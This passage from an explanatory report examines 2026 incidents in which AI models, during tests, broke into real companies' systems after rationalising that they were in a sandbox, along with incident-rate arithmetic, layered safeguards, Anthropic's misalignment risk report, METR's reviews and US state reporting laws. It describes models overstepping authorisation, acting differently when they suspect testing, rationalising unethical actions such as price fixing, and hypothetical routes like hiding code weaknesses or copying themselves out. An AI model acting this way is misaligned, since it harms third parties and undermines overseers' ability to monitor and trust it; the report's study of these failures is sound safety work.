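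The research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, but later corrected this conclusion and stopped. In July, Anthropic had described stopping unprompted as the behaviour it most wanted to see, while cautioning that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, according to a quotation in Constellation Research. In most reruns the same model carried on, so the caution was justified.

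Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was permitted, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic judges that the models showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It considers both faults more serious than anything it had previously reported about its models. It also found that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, didn't try to hide what they did, and in some cases tried to stop the task.

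The false prompt partly excuses the models' behavior, since a person told that an exercise was sealed off might also explain away some odd details. The excuse is strongest for Opus 4.7, because clearer information changed what it did, and weaker for Mythos 5, which continued when the evidence got stronger. The reruns are better evidence than the models' own explanations, though Anthropic was assessing its own products and hadn't yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

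Models can also misbehave without a wrong prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions on live systems.

These incidents may be real examples of models behaving worse because they suspect a test. Mythos 5 and the research model both mistook the real internet for a simulation, or claimed to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found harmless examples of the same confusion in everyday use, in which Gemini's reasoning described a real user's request as a test and Gemini adjusted its answer.

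### How likely the same faults are in ordinary use

Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, because ordinary users don't tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released products have further safeguards. That is plausible for break-ins but less convincing for the two underlying faults, which don't depend on hacking. In one of Anthropic's milder examples, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business test after describing the practice as unethical. The coding agents that broke explicit constraints may have had a similar fault, though most did far less damage.

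We can't estimate a rate for ordinary use from these incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. But after finding the fourth, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of tests, training and other internal activity and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower because most of the added records gave the models no comparable opportunity to cause such an incident.

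A more informative rate would count only the runs in which a model had a comparable opportunity. Anthropic came closer to this by simulating the Mythos 5 situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. So the incidents were rare mainly because models seldom encountered that situation, and a company that gave such a model the same opportunity every day would have little reason to rely on the rate of one in 120 million.

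Other developers made similar disclosures that summer. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agent, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists further announcements from OpenAI on 16 September and Google on 18 September. Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, groups the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK institute cases together and lists deception and scheming among the behaviours involved. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, so that description doesn't fit every case.

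Disclosures of these incidents surged between July and September, but the incidents themselves go back at least to January. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Much of the surge therefore came from companies starting to search their records.

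Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first review used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, but the agent missed the set containing the January incident. The company found it only while gathering records for METR. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Many of those may turn out to be trivial. Until the companies publish how many they confirmed and how many runs they searched, a rise in known incidents will mostly reflect how much people are searching.

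## How the evidence is used: risk reports, outside reviews and rules

Developers have to decide what to release long before anyone knows how often it will fail. They deal with this partly by combining safeguards, so that no single one has to work every time, and by explaining in writing why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside reviewers check some of these explanations, and three American states have passed laws about them.

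### The arithmetic of combined safeguards

Combining safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, which represent training, measures added to the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to cope with harm. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

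Suppose a company trains its coding agent to ask before risky deletions, adds a filter that blocks suspicious commands, and has a monitor that can halt the agent. Each of these misses 10% of dangerous deletions. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 dangerous deletions, ten would go through.

Without independence, the correct formula is

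P(all miss) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where A, B and C are misses by the training, the filter and the monitor, and the bar means "given that". The company's tests of each safeguard give it P(A), P(B) and P(C). They don't tell it how well the filter works on the deletions that the training has already failed to prevent.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous deletions look exactly like routine tidying, perhaps because a folder is really a junction to somewhere else, and that all three safeguards miss every one of them. For each safeguard's overall miss rate to stay at 10%, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining deletions. The share that gets past all three is then

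0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

About 501 of the 10,000 deletions now go through instead of ten, although each safeguard's score is unchanged. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would only reduce the 501 to 500. A backup that can restore nine in ten deleted folders, whatever the reason for the deletion, would reduce the unrecovered losses to about 50. The company would therefore do better to add a different kind of protection than another similar check, and to test its filter on the cases the training missed.

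Safeguards often share a weakness because they depend on the same assumption. PocketOS kept its latest backups on the same volume as its live data, so losing that volume would mean losing both. When models broke into real companies during tests in 2026, the mistaken belief that they had no internet access probably weakened the containment, the models' caution and the scrutiny of their work. The Singapore Consensus raises a related concern about AI companies' growing use of AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, because people may struggle to verify that oversight.

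The arithmetic also holds only if every safeguard is switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In the example above, turning off one of three independent safeguards would raise the share of failures that get through from 0.1% to 1%.

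An average miss rate is even less reliable when someone is looking for the misses. For major models released up to July 2025, according to the key update, attackers who had ten tries at planting instructions succeeded at least once about half the time. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that missed only about 7% of them would produce that result.

### Preparing for the failures that get through

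The key update mentions society's ability to cope with harm but doesn't examine it. The Singapore Consensus has since made "societal resilience" one of its four main research areas, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control. Its contributors concluded from the growing number of misuse incidents and malfunctions that prevention is not enough.

Most of the examples in the Consensus concern misuse. They include helping defenders patch vulnerable software faster and having companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would still help if an attacker used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. For ordinary operation, the Consensus includes shared procedures for reporting and responding to incidents, and ways to identify agents so that people can trace who or what took an action.

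The accompanying report on agents lists ten principles for managing them. Several would limit the damage from an accident even if no one predicted it. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and "interruptibility" means people can stop it partway through.

Resilience is limited because some harm is permanent. A company can restore a deleted folder from a backup, but it can't recall a leaked medical record or a false accusation that thousands of people have read. The company has to rely on prevention for irreversible actions, even though prevention sometimes fails.

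The Singapore Consensus also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. For instance, storing PocketOS's backups elsewhere would have taken no new research. Risk reports, outside reviews and laws are meant to provide some of that accountability.

### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

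Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a 186-page assessment of the company's models as of 15 July 2026. It covers risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

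The rating uses a narrow definition of misalignment. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation inside a model counts as misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Honest mistakes don't count, as in Google DeepMind's definition, and neither does sloppy code.

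Misaligned behaviour affects the rating only if it could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic considers eight ways this might happen. For example, a model might secretly do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code for later models to use, corrupt those models' training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into kinds and adds up the risk from each:

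risk = sum of (probability it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nothing prevents).

The company gives its estimates in words rather than numbers. "Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so testers would expect to see it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that testers could miss it.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate of its likelihood or harm | Would Anthropic's measures prevent or limit a catastrophe? |
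|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm | Likely |

Mowshowitz notes that the formula is correct by definition, but its terms are still hard to estimate. Much of Anthropic's case depends on its claim that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", such as the ability to plan something complicated without writing the plan down. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

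An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 40%, and Anthropic's monitoring would miss 80% of the resulting harm. If it doesn't, the figures are 1% and 2%. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of misalignment is about 5% and the share of harm missed about 10%. Multiplying those averages gives 0.5%. The correct calculation is

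0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2%, more than six times as high. The reason is the same as for the three safeguards on deletions, because one hidden condition makes several protections fail together.

A similar problem affects Anthropic's argument about monitoring. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that the monitoring would catch it at least once. If each of 50 steps had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if the monitoring can't recognise that kind of plan at all, 50 steps are no more likely to set it off than one. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't notice the break-ins during its own tests until events at OpenAI led it to search its records.

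His best objection is that the trigger for context-dependent misalignment might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. He also argues that preparing for the eight listed routes is weak evidence of readiness for an unlisted one.

Anthropic concedes part of this, warning that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. It would have rated the risk "very low" based on its claims alone, but chose "low" because of the increased uncertainty. Raising the rating was sensible, but it gives readers little idea of how much the company's confidence fell.

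The effect on the company's decisions is also hard to trace. Axios reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release a stronger internal model, called Model 2, but wasn't slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for keeping the model internal, including that the company built it for specialised work. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after further incidents came to light, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

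### METR's partial agreement

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

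Their reason for agreeing may not apply for long. If a model is safe because it lacks the skill to carry out a catastrophic plan, the case for its safety weakens with each more capable successor. Evidence that a model had no inclination to cause harm would hold up better, provided later training didn't change that. A lack of skill is also no reassurance about ordinary accidents, which depend more on an agent's permissions than on its skill.

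Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a more serious criticism than it may seem. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If they would also produce that verdict 60% of the time when the risk is high, the reader's estimate after seeing it should be

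(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

Methods that would miss a high risk only 5% of the time would lower the estimate to about 0.6%. These figures are also invented, but they show why a verdict of "low" is weak evidence until someone has tested whether the methods can produce any other verdict. Anthropic or METR could test this by secretly giving a model a harmful tendency and checking whether the assessors find it.

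Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

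Earlier reviews had led to revisions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and objected mainly that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic sent METR a revised version within three weeks of the original. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and again expected Anthropic to revise the public text. These exchanges are modest evidence that outside criticism improves the reports, though improving a report's wording doesn't make the model safer.

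Anthropic has since given reviewers more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. But more access for reviewers doesn't always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw a lot of private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

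That is a reasonable commercial concern, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This public disagreement makes METR easier to trust on the points where it agrees with Anthropic.

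Cotra thinks the science isn't yet good enough to justify the enthusiasm for outside audits. An accountant can check a company's books because accountants agree on what profit is and how to measure it. There are no agreed methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might undermine human control, and AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wants the companies to publish more of the evidence itself, so that researchers can work out what good standards would look like. Her argument applies less to common failures, because an auditor with access to the logs could already check a claim that an agent makes fewer than one unrequested deletion in 10,000 tasks.

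### What three states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make some of these voluntary practices mandatory for large developers. The main practice is publishing a safety framework, which describes the tests and protective measures a company intends to use as its models become more capable. According to the key update, at least 12 companies had one by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

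SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's similar law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

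California's law covers both misuse and unprompted misbehaviour, but only in the most extreme cases. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways. The model might give expert-level help with biological, chemical or similar weapons, which is misuse, or evade the control of its developer or user, which is unprompted. It might also carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, which could be either. New York modelled the final version of its act on California's, so the same division should largely apply there.

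SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or its weights. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

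Hardly any of the failures in earlier sections would meet that standard. The PocketOS outage hurt nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The disobeyed instructions and false claims of success that programmers complain about fall even further short. Even the break-ins during Anthropic's tests would probably not have required a report, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them. Anthropic disclosed them anyway, but a less open developer could have chosen not to.

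The category for deception is the most useful for ordinary operation, because it could give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. But the developer has to notice the deception first. A company with poor monitoring will have less to report than a careful one, so a low number of reports could be a sign of poor monitoring.

Frameworks could cover more everyday failures, but each developer largely decides what to promise in its own. In an exchange quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, which he said contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility and had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

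Calvin's criticism is important because Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use. If he is right about the framework, the company has made no legally binding promises about the setting where it thinks most of the misalignment risk lies.

Illinois's audits will have the same limitation if auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework. A company that promised a weak test and ran it would pass. An audit could still catch simpler lapses, such as a filter that was off for 11 months, because the auditor would only have to compare the safeguards the company said it was running with those it actually ran.

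None of these laws would give a business an estimate of how often an agent is likely to damage its files. A reporting rule could provide one at little extra cost if it required developers to publish the number of severe unrequested actions they find in monitored use, the number of tasks they monitor, and the share of planted failures their monitoring catches. From these figures, outsiders could estimate a failure rate and correct it for missed cases.
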